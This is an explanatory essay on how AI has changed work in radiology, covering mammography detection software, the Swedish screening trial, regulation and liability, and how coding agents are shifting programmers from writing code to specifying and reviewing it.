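Computer-aided detection was an attempt to automate part of the reading itself. In breast cancer screening, radiologists read large numbers of mammograms, or breast X-rays, from women with no symptoms, very few of whom have cancer. A tired reader can easily miss a faint sign. The software searched each mammogram for patterns that may indicate cancer, such as clusters of tiny calcium specks or dense lumps, and marked them. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram first, then display the marks and recheck those places.

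In early trials, radiologists using computer-aided detection software read mammograms more accurately than those without it. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the software for mammography in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare began paying radiologists about $7 more for each screening mammogram when they used it. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74% of US mammograms, according to Works in Progress.

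Results in ordinary clinics were much worse. Researchers analysed about 430,000 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 from about 200,000 women at 43 community clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. Seven clinics adopted the software during that time. Their doctors did 20% more biopsies than before but found no more cancer. The study was not randomised and used an early version of the software, but several other large clinical studies had similar findings, according to Works in Progress.

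A second radiologist was a better safeguard than the software. A comparison of ten trials of computer aids with seventeen studies of *double reading*, in which two people read each mammogram, found that doctors using the software detected no more cancers but called back 10% more women for further tests. With double reading, doctors detected more cancers and called back slightly fewer women. Callbacks may have differed because a second radiologist can argue that the first one's suspicion is unfounded, while the software could only add suspicions.

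The early trials may have misled people because radiologists read differently when they know they are being tested. One study followed 27 mammogram readers and found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a standard test set and their accuracy with real patients.

### Why every mark needed a person

A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and five have cancer. The software marks four of the five cancers and adds an average of one false mark per mammogram. The radiologist must then judge 1,004 marks, of which four are cancers. Dismissing the other 1,000 takes time, and the radiologist must do it without becoming careless about the four.

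If a radiologist would call back 100 women without the software, and the software makes 1,000 false marks, the radiologist could correctly dismiss 99% of those marks and still call back ten more women, a rise of 10%.

The radiologist cannot skip the unmarked areas either, because the fifth cancer is in one of them. A radiologist who pays less attention there shows *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, despite other evidence. Since radiologists could not assume that a mark meant cancer or that a blank area meant healthy tissue, they had to examine the whole image as before and then check the software's marks.

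More accurate software would have made fewer false marks, but radiologists might still have had to read every mammogram. To change that, the software would have had to identify mammograms they could safely leave unread, as Vara's system is now meant to do. Even accurate marks on suspicious places don't identify those mammograms unless the absence of marks reliably indicates that there is no cancer.

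Radiologists used the software widely but could never stop checking it, so wide use is poor evidence that a machine has solved a task. Medicare's payment probably contributed to the wide use. Fortran's early users adopted the compiler because it lowered their own costs, but until 2018 Medicare paid the extra $7 whether or not the software's marks had helped anyone.

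## Radiology with AI: what machines read and what radiologists do

In November 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thought it completely obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. In *Should I have become a radiologist?*, Kawthalkar recalls ignoring the advice as a third-year trainee.

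The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. A machine can read images better than a radiologist while hospitals still need more radiologists. The advice turned out badly for anyone who followed it, but the prediction came true quickly on standard tests of single tasks. Works in Progress reports that CheXNet, a program released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists.

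### Posts, pay and vacancies

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, cited in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, July 2026). In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs for radiologists, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before.

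Works in Progress gives radiologists' average pay as $520,000 for 2025, while Fortune gives $571,000. Both figures come from Medscape, a medical news site that surveys doctors every year, but they cover different years. The $520,000 appeared in Medscape's 2025 report but was pay for 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *29 physician specialties ranked by pay*. Radiology Business' *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty* reports that Medscape later corrected it to $526,000. The $571,000 is pay for 2025, from the 2026 report. It is 9% above the corrected figure, but only about 177 radiologists took part in that survey, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*.

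A year earlier, Doximity, an online network for doctors, published an almost identical average of $571,749 in a report that Allegretto summarises in *Doximity*. That report used responses from 2024, so the two surveys differ by about $46,000 for the same year. Both show pay rising. Doximity's next report put the increase in 2025 at 6.6%, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*.

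Demand for scans would probably have grown without AI, because Americans have been getting older and more of them have health insurance. The figures therefore don't show that AI created the demand, only that it has not yet taken over enough work to cancel out the growth.

### What Hinton says now

In May 2025 Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images (*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, 2025). He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he expected a radiologist and an AI system together to interpret most medical images within a few years.

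Hinton went further in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, where he called the forecast "way early" and gave two reasons. Demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when AI makes reading them cheaper. He had also misunderstood the job, because his idea of a radiologist came from a former student who did not much like people and had found a post that consisted only of interpreting scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. He does not know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

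The argument about elastic demand needs stronger conditions than Hinton gives. If radiologists' wages make up 30% of the price of a scan, as in the earlier illustrative calculation, the elasticity has to reach about 4 before extra scans fully replace the hours that the machine saves. Radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, also have to take the extra scans. Jones and O'Donnell (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 technologists and is roughly 600 short. Where technologists are the bottleneck, faster reading shortens the wait for a report but can do little to increase the number of scans.

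### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on what AI can take over comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial there. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading. They later excluded 19 women from the analysis.

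In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious places for the radiologists.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
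| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. Readers missed some of these tumours, and others grew after the screening. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the numbers were so small that the difference could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could.

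The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. The percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but interval cancers fell by about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Many would presumably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, but some might never have harmed the woman. Reassuringly, the improvement held for invasive cancers but not for *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89.

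False alarms did not increase. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of each group had a false positive. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI group for further tests and 2.0% in the other group. This was a clear improvement on the older computer-aided detection software, which had increased callbacks without finding more cancers.

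Earlier results from the trial also showed that AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. Without AI, 100 mammograms need 200 readings. A 44% reduction leaves about 112, so about 12 in every 100 mammograms went to a second radiologist.

In the trial, the program decided which mammograms needed a second reader, and it replaced the second reader for the rest. Nobody checked each score, so the program did the sorting by itself. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and radiologists still decided which women to call back.

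The 44% saving is in readings, not hours. The saving in time is smaller if radiologists spend longer on a mammogram when they know no colleague will look at it. Dropping the second reading also saves nothing where only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Korea's national programme works this way. Radiologists there found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, but they still had to read every mammogram.

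Software has improved since the trial began, though unevenly. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version of Transpara used in Sweden with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It did no better on interval cancers, which appear after a clear screening result. Both versions had given the top score to about 45% of them.

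### Tools that answer one question

Breast screening suits AI unusually well because radiologists check every image for the same thing. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,400 AI medical devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Most do only one task. A hospital that wants help with a chest CT may need one program for lung nodules, another for broken ribs and a third for calcium in the arteries. The radiologist gets a list of separate answers and still has to describe the whole image. Works in Progress found that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer accounted for about 60% of the programs but only a minority of Americans' scans.

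*Vision language models*, which take in images and produce text, could remove this limit by describing everything in a scan at once. In *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, Seth expects them to take on a larger share of interpretation in the coming years but still sees significant gaps in 2026. Seth is a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists, so he has reasons both to promote AI and to reassure his customers. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* mentions a finding by Stanford researchers that AI imaging tools can produce diagnoses for X-rays they have never analysed. A fluent report based on nothing looks much like a good one, so it may be harder to spot than a narrow program's failure, which may leave an obvious gap in the list of answers.

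General AI has been easier to apply to the text of reports than to the images. Rad AI's main product uses the radiologist's dictation to write the *impression*, the short conclusion at the end of a report. Imaging Technology News reports that this saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. The product can work for many kinds of scan because the radiologist has already interpreted the images and can quickly check a few sentences against their own dictation.

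### Results at other hospitals

A program that reads scans well at one hospital may do much worse at another. Works in Progress reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points. Scanners differ, hospitals record data differently, and developers tend to train programs on clear images with an undisputed diagnosis. One radiologist described a program that mistook surgical staples for bleeding because staples make bright streaks on a scan. Of the programs from 2024 whose makers reported where they tested them, 38% were tested at only one hospital.

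This objection is now weaker for mammography, because researchers have tested AI on large numbers of women in ordinary screening programmes in Sweden, Norway and Korea. That evidence does not apply to other scans, so a hospital that buys a program for pneumonia still needs to test it on its own patients.

It would help if makers stated when a program is likely to fail. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. A hospital that knows this in advance can keep those scans away from the tool, instead of discovering the problem through a missed diagnosis. In Meyer's terms, the patient holding still is a precondition for using the tool.

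### Who may sign the report

American rules require the maker of a program that helps a doctor to show that it performs as well as similar tools already on sale. If the program works alone, the maker must also show that it will reject any image it can't handle, such as one that is blurry or comes from an unusual scanner.

IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, is one of the few programs that have met this standard. It requires an adult patient with no earlier diagnosis of such damage and two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils the photographs, the program stops and refers the patient to a specialist. Such conditions are much easier to specify for two photographs of an eye than for a CT scan of the abdomen, which can show hundreds of different abnormalities across many organs.

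Even if the FDA approved an autonomous reader, payment would still be an obstacle. As of July 2026, Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers in the United States, paid for a radiology examination only if a licensed physician did the final reading, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* reports that radiologists' two main American societies asked the FDA to delay creating an approval route for autonomous AI. They argued that many algorithms performed poorly on varied groups of patients and that nobody had good criteria for showing that a program would work everywhere. The argument was sound, although the societies' members also stood to lose work.

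Europe has moved faster. Vara's clearance allows its AI to read clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist, whereas in the Swedish trial at least one radiologist still read every woman's mammogram.

### Who pays for a mistake

When a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient can sue, and the radiologist's insurer pays. Diagnostic mistakes account for roughly a third of malpractice payouts in the United States. Insurers worry more about software because a single fault can harm many patients before anyone notices. Many contracts therefore cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley sells a policy with an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

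Seth argues that without a radiologist, the hospital, the doctor who ordered the scan and the software company would dispute who was responsible for the diagnosis. Companies currently avoid this problem by selling their programs as decision support and disclaiming that responsibility.

Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, pays for damage caused by the program's errors if the clinic uses it exactly as the FDA label requires. Meyer's courier accepted responsibility on similar terms, for packages under 5 kilograms. A contract can therefore settle liability where a company trusts its product and can define the cases it covers. Few companies that sell radiology software have been willing to accept liability this way, which may be the best indication of how far they trust their products.

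### What radiologists do all day

Hinton's former student was unusual, at least among hospital radiologists. Those in the 2012 study of three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

A reader of Works in Progress objected that many radiologists now work entirely from home, see no patients and have little contact with other doctors. If AI halved the time needed to read a scan, a hospital radiologist who reads for 36% of the day would save 18% of it, while a remote radiologist who reads for 90% would save 45%. A company that employs remote radiologists could then handle the same scans with little more than half the staff.

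Hospital jobs have not changed as much as the objection suggests. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* found that only 12.8% of hospital systems' advertisements for radiologists offered remote work in the first three months of 2026. But many radiologists work for private practices and other companies, whose staff may spend their days very differently. A founder of Rad AI told Imaging Technology News that reporting took up 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. He has a product to sell, and his figure may not be comparable with the 36% because he probably counts looking at the images as part of reporting.

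### Moving up or reading more

At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, some radiologists have clearly moved to higher-level work. Theodora Potretzke, who specialises in the kidneys, used to measure kidney volume largely by hand with a ruler on the screen, which was slow and gave varying results. She helped the clinic's AI team design a program to do it and checked its measurements during development. Now she clicks an icon and gets a consistently accurate answer, which saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time. She told Lohr that she was very comfortable handing over this task but was not ready to give up the interpretation.

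A kidney measurement has a correct answer that people can verify while developing the AI, so a radiologist can reasonably stop checking each one. What the measurement means for a particular patient depends on the patient's history and what the doctor is trying to decide. The clinic also uses AI to speed up MRI and CT scans and clean up the images, and its radiologists work from the results. It uses more than 250 AI models altogether, yet its radiology staff has grown by 55% since 2016, to more than 400.

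Mayo's radiology department has a 40-person AI team, but few other hospitals do, and AI may do more modest work elsewhere. *AI Eases Nevada's Severe Radiologist Shortage* (Fox News Radio, 2026) reports that clinics in Nevada, which has only nine radiologists per 100,000 residents, use AI for administrative tasks and leave the final diagnosis to doctors. *How AI is reshaping radiology* (Delaware Public Media, 2026) reports that some new practices call themselves "AI-native" and claim to make radiologists more efficient.

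Herpfer argues that when AI helps with reading and report writing, doctors spend more time on their other tasks. The 2012 study is too old to test this, but there is some evidence against it. Radiologists' most hands-on work is *interventional radiology*, in which they treat patients by using images to guide needles and thin tubes through the body. If radiologists were using spare time to work with patients, one might expect more of them to do these procedures. Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026) reports, from Medicare records of 46,533 radiologists, that the share who did any interventional work fell from 66.9% in 2008 to 49.6% in 2023. The share who did almost nothing else rose from 4.1% to 8.8%.

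Most of this change came before AI was common, and it partly reflects interventional radiology becoming its own specialty. Still, it leaves about half of radiologists with no procedures to perform if machines take over the reading. Employers also value the procedures. Interventional radiologists' pay rose by 10.8% in 2025, the largest increase of any specialty in Doximity's survey.

Radiologists who use AI to read scans have a new task, which is judging its output. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford gives the example of a program that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. Radiologists would still find some of the nodules the program missed, so its higher rate is not enough reason to replace them. If there are 1,000 nodules and radiologists can find half of the 50 that the program misses, together they find 975, which is 25 more than the program alone. To find those 25, however, a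 radiologist has to search every scan in full, so the hospital gains accuracy but saves no reading time.

Kottler's approach comes closer to higher-level work. She suggests recording how often each radiologist agrees with a program, and having a colleague talk to anyone who accepts its answer 99 times in 100 when it is right only 95 times. Whoever does this is supervising people and software together instead of reading individual scans. A department needs far fewer people for that than for reading.

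### The dispute that Mitchell Katz began

On 25 March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a panel in New York that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment", provided that hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* describes his plan, in which AI would do the first reading of mammograms and X-rays and radiologists would check only the images flagged as abnormal. Katz thought this would save a lot of money and let more women have breast screening.

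Two other hospital chiefs on the panel supported him. Sandra Scott, whose small Brooklyn hospital has little money to spare, called the idea "a game-changer". David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center network said that among women not at high risk, only about 3 in 10,000 of the negative results from the network's AI were wrong.

The meaning of that figure depends on how many of the women had cancer. Three misses would be 6% of the cancers if 50 in 10,000 women had cancer, but 30% if only ten did. The meaning also depends on how long the hospital followed the women afterwards, since a missed cancer may take a year or two to become apparent.

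Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt to use AI without a human reader would immediately lead to patients' deaths. Doctors Council (2026), the union that represents doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it was deeply disappointed and would ask him to explain. It accepted technology that strengthened doctors' judgement but not technology that replaced it.

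Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned how much replacing radiologists with AI would save. AuntMinnie's *ARRS: Radiology chief fires back* reports his calculation that radiologists' pay is less than 1% of the county system's $9.2 billion budget, so dismissing all of them would save under $92 million. The system expects a $1.2 billion deficit within four years. Brunner also doubted that the technology was ready or that lawyers and legislators would let the rules change.

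Brunner's arithmetic is a good argument against the idea that AI could rescue a hospital's finances, but a weaker one against Katz's point about access, because a hospital system that cannot find enough radiologists may have to limit screening even if they account for a small share of its budget. Ninety million dollars would also pay for a lot of other care.

On safety, both sides went beyond the evidence. Katz's plan would leave most women with no human reader, whereas every woman in the Swedish trial had at least one. Another prospective trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to what he proposed. In that trial, AI alone found 2% fewer cancers than two radiologists, with a margin of uncertainty from 7% fewer to 4% more, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. This makes Suhail's prediction of immediate deaths hard to defend for mammograms. But the result covers only mammograms, and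 Katz also spoke of X-rays and of replacing "a great deal" of radiologists, who spend much of their time on scans for which no comparable trial exists.

### Regulation or the work itself

Katz thinks rules keep radiologists in their jobs, while his critics mostly credit the difficulty of the work. Looking at tools the rules already allow can help separate these explanations. An American hospital may use any of the roughly one thousand cleared radiology programs to assist its doctors. Works in Progress cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI at all, and Seth still puts the share at roughly half. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of those who had begun using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. A ban on autonomous reading cannot explain disappointing results from tools that were never meant to be autonomous. The programs' narrowness and uneven performance explain more,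 although the approval process may itself encourage narrow programs, because it is easier to prove a claim about one abnormality than about fifty.

For screening mammograms, by contrast, the rules on approval, payment and liability probably do preserve work that a machine could take over. The examinations are alike, nearly all are normal, and large trials have measured what happens when AI does part of the reading. A programme that has two radiologists read each of 1,000 mammograms needs 2,000 human readings. The Swedish method needs about 1,120. If AI reported 600 of the mammograms as normal by itself and two radiologists read each of the other 400, the programme would need 800.

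European screening programmes can now try using Vara's system to read clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. If they do, the approval rule was the main obstacle. If they keep radiologists reading these mammograms despite the clearance, the reason must be liability, patients' wishes or what radiologists notice on a mammogram that the software classifies as normal.

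## Programming with AI agents: from writing code to specifying and reviewing it

A *coding agent* is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language and writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. Programmers who use one write less code themselves and spend more time specifying what the code should do and reviewing the result. Some of them compare this change to the arrival of compilers, but programmers soon stopped reading compiler output, while people still read most of the code that agents write.

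The first AI coding tools completed the line a programmer was typing. The next generation wrote code from a description while the programmer followed each step. Addy Osmani's *The Factory Model* (2026) describes a third generation that works alone for half an hour to several days. These agents install the software they need, write code and tests, look up errors, fix them and return a finished change.

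### One change from request to merge

*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) describes an example based on a real session at Meta. When a customer or team left a shared computer system, a small program deleted their records from several databases. The databases limited the rate of deletions, and the program wasted much of this allowance by trying to delete every possible type of record, whether or not any existed. A developer used an AI assistant to rewrite the program so that it would first check which records existed and delete only those.

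The resulting change was more than 100,000 characters long, or roughly forty printed pages, and affected many files. In a typical session of this kind, the work divides as follows:

| Step | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | | Notice the waste and decide how the program should work |
| Writing | Reads the existing code, edits the files, runs the tests and corrects failures | Answer questions and correct misunderstandings |
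| Checking | Reports the test results | Try the program and decide whether it does what they wanted |
| Code review | May point out faults | A second programmer reads the change, asks for corrections and approves it |
| Merge | | Add the change to the shared code and answer for it afterwards |

Writing the code used to take most of the effort, and it now goes quickly. Half of the sessions that Paltenghi and Chandra could fully assess took about 14 minutes or less. But writing code also involves many small decisions. In this case, the program should not count a record it cannot read as a failed deletion, and it should still clean up one of a customer's two lists if the other is empty. Programmers have to think about such decisions when they write the code by hand, but may never learn of them when an agent writes it.

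### The argument that agents are the next compilers

Anil Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, recalls programmers who at first checked the assembly code that their tools produced, but stopped once they trusted the tools. Dash thinks the same may now happen to code in languages such as Python. In the teams he has in mind, people write no code. They write the specifications, give the agents enough context, pay for spare attempts so that some can fail, and test every result, including through tests by a named, accountable person. The code then becomes like the output of a compiler, which almost nobody reads. Writing elegant Python would become a specialist skill, as hand-tuning assembly code is today.

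Osmani also sees agents as the next step in a long move toward higher abstraction, but he thinks people still need to read the code. Agents make mistakes without signaling doubt, and their work looks good enough to get past a casual reviewer, so reviewers need more skill than before. Osmani calls human review "the safety system" until better ways of verifying code exist. He also expects specifications to matter more as one person directs more agents, because fifty agents given a vague requirement may each get it wrong in a slightly different way.

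Some programmers have already changed their habits. Matt Webb, quoted in Willison (2026), says he looks at lines of code less than ever and thinks about architecture, the overall design of a program, more than ever.

Even a perfect agent would speed up only part of a programmer's work. For example, if writing code takes 40% of a programmer's week, removing that task entirely lets the programmer do at most 1.67 times as much. The essay *Let's talk about LLMs* compares today's tools to automatic programming, an old hope whose history Parnas reviewed. The essay draws on Fred Brooks, who did not believe that higher-level languages alone could make programming dramatically easier, because much of the difficulty lies in deciding what the program should do.

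### Requests without an exact meaning

AI agents only partly meet the conditions that let programmers stop reading a compiler's output. With a compiler, a manual defined every statement, the same statements always gave the same answers, programmers could trace errors to what they had written, and many users found the compiler's faults.

No manual defines exactly what a request in ordinary language means. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of asking an AI model to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. If the list is [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one program keeps a single copy of each number and returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another removes every number that appears more than once and returns [1, 3, 4]. Both programs do what the request says. A typical AI model writes the first, so a user who wanted the second will get code that runs without errors but gives the wrong answer.

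Alperen Keles asks whether a model that never made things up and always produced a plausible program for a request would count as a compiler. Judging by this example, it would not, because both programs are plausible.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the classic case against programming in ordinary language in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979). He argued that giving the machine more of the work does not necessarily leave people with less, as supporters of the idea assumed, because communication between the two is also work, and changing how they communicate can increase the work on both sides. He cited the history of mathematics, which in his account stagnated while people wrote it in words and advanced when Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole gave it symbols. The few simple rules that a formal text must obey exclude many kinds of nonsense that are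 easy to write in ordinary language without noticing. For the same reason, Dijkstra valued programming languages that turned a silly mistake into an error message instead of a wrong answer.

Dijkstra also suspected that machines people could program in their native languages would be as hard to build as to use. Companies have since built them, and untrained people use them to make working software. But his argument about ambiguity does not depend on that forecast, and better models do not remove the ambiguity.

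One reply to Dijkstra is that customers have always described what they want in ordinary language, and programmers have always had to work out what they meant. Agents now do some of this interpretation, and they can ask questions as programmers do. They can also read the existing program, which is written in a formal language. Paltenghi and Chandra suggest that a specification therefore needs to be exact only about what the agent cannot find in the existing code, such as a limit or a business rule. This helps most when the agent is changing an established program and least when it is starting a new one.

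### Output that varies and code that people keep

Agents do not produce the same program each time. Paltenghi and Chandra ran an agent three times on the same written specification for each of 72 tasks and measured how much the text of the results overlapped, with identical files scoring 1. Pairs of successful attempts scored 0.89 on average. Pairs of failed attempts scored 0.86, which suggests that a gap in a specification often leads the agent to the same mistake. Getting similar code from two runs is therefore not good evidence that the code is right.

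This variation does little harm if the team keeps the code it has tested, as teams usually do. Fortran users, by contrast, kept their Fortran statements and recompiled them after each change, so they could throw the old machine code away. People who use agents generally keep the generated code and ask the agent to change it, and the original request may survive only in the record of a conversation. Someone who has to correct the program a year later works from the code, so a request to an agent is more like an instruction to a colleague than a line of Fortran.

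Errors are also harder to trace with an agent than with a compiler. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* explains that when a C or Python program misbehaves, the programmer is much more likely to have misunderstood the language than to have found a compiler bug, so reading the source code is a good way to find the mistake. With an agent, the request may have been unclear, the agent may have misinterpreted a clear request, or it may have understood the request and written faulty code. Rereading the request often doesn't show which happened, so the programmer has to read the code, which the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

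The last condition is partly met. Aaron Eline points out in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (2026) that a dependable compiler is the product of a software community, not just a piece of code. Millions of people use the same few AI models, and their developers can correct common faults in the next version. But when an agent misunderstands one company's request, other users are unlikely to encounter and report the same problem. A new model may also respond differently to a request that the old one handled well.

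### Specifications that a computer can check

Dijkstra guessed that if people had only ever been able to instruct computers in their native languages, computer scientists would have spent most of their time trying to get from those languages to a formal system. Lahiri similarly proposes that an AI model turn the user's request into a formal specification, and that other software then check the code against it.

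The simplest formal specification is a test, for example that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should give [1, 3, 4]. A test covers only the inputs that someone thought of, while a postcondition in Meyer's sense covers every input the program receives. For the second meaning of "remove duplicates", Lahiri writes a postcondition in Python with two conditions: every number in the result must appear exactly once in the original list, and every number that appears exactly once in the original list must be in the result. The answer [1, 2, 3, 4] fails the first condition because 2 appears twice in the original list.

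Python can check this postcondition only when the program runs. Tools for languages such as Dafny try to prove that the program meets its specification for every possible input. In a few specialised fields, software can generate the program from the specification. One such system has produced provably correct code for reading 20 standard formats of network data.

But the specification can itself be wrong. Lahiri's postcondition would also accept [4, 3, 1, 1], because it doesn't restrict the order of the result or prevent repeated numbers. Lahiri describes a similar gap in a published specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it strong, but an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists have elements in common.

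Software found that gap by altering correct answers and testing whether the specification rejected them. This can show that a specification is too loose, but only the user knows what they meant, so someone still has to ask them. A system called TiCoder generates several programs from one request, looks for inputs on which they disagree and asks the user which answer is right. In a trial with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The developers only had to judge examples, not write formal logic.

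Most of this evidence comes from short, self-contained exercises. Lahiri acknowledges that large programs are harder to specify because they change shared data, do several things at once and depend on other systems. Most requests are for changes to an existing program, so the specification must also cover what should stay the same.

### Rebuilding a program from its specification

Paltenghi and Chandra tried a less formal method on real work. An AI model read the conversation between a developer and an agent, along with the resulting code, and wrote a specification in ordinary language. A second agent, which had not seen the conversation or the resulting code, then tried to make the same change to the existing code by following the specification. If it succeeded, the specification must have contained everything important that the agent could not find in the existing code.

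Each attempt could score up to 6 points: up to three for passing tests, up to two for meeting a separate list of conditions, and one for an overall comparison with the original. For the program that deleted old records, the attempt based on the AI-written specification scored 6. The attempt based on the developer's own summary scored 0.5, because it failed both tests and met only three of the 12 conditions. The summary did not, for instance, distinguish a failed read from a failed deletion. Developers write such summaries for colleagues who have the code in front of them, so they leave out many details that someone starting from scratch would need.

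Across the tasks, the AI-written specifications scored 5.06 on average and the developers' summaries 4.23. The code was on average more than five times as long as its specification, so a reviewer could read the specification much faster. After up to three rounds of improvement, the average score reached 5.74, but the researchers kept each task's best score, so the average could not have fallen.

Before those improvements, only 54% of the attempts passed all three kinds of check, even though the model that wrote the specification had been given the finished code. Some of the failures may be due to the checks themselves, since nine of the 81 original changes that the researchers assessed also failed them. Still, with a pass rate anywhere near this, a team could not safely discard its code and keep only the specification.

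The method has another limit as a replacement for code review. The specification describes what the agent built, so if the agent misunderstood the developer and the developer did not notice, the specification may record the misunderstanding and a second agent may reproduce it perfectly. The mistake will not show in the score, but a reviewer who reads the specification may catch it.

### What reviewers at one company reported

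In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues give the best account of how agents have changed code review. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them chosen for reviewing an unusually large number of changes. In July and August 2026 they surveyed a random sample of the company's developers and received 2,590 usable responses.

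Smaller groups, mostly of 242 to 322 people, answered the questions about what had changed since AI began writing code. The rest of each group gave a neutral answer.

| Change since AI began writing code | Yes | No, or the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| My reviews focus more on higher-level concerns, such as design and intent | 71% | 14% |
| Reviewing feels less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |
| Changes are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
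| I spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Keeping up with the number of reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Reviewing drains me more | 56% | 24% |
| Authors are more often unable to explain their changes | 49% | 26% |
| My reviews are less thorough than I want more often | 47% | 19% |
| Authors discuss the design with me less before submitting a change | 44% | 20% |
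| Code is subtly incorrect more often | 40% | 26% |

The first row appears to show a profession moving to higher-level work, but the interviews suggest two different reasons for the change. Some reviewers trusted AI to remove small faults before they looked at a change to the code, so they could focus on its design. Others had so many changes to read that they could examine only the main points, and they weren't sure that anything else was checking the rest. The survey cannot show how many reviewers were in each group.

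Agents have also made it harder for reviewers to judge how carefully to read each change. Reviewers used to look less closely at changes from colleagues whose code usually worked. One now checks every change as closely as an intern's work, because he cannot tell how much of it the author has read. Some authors pass reviewers' comments on to an agent, which helps explain the decline in mentoring. One reviewer felt like "just a pass through back to these LLMs", the large language models that agents run on.

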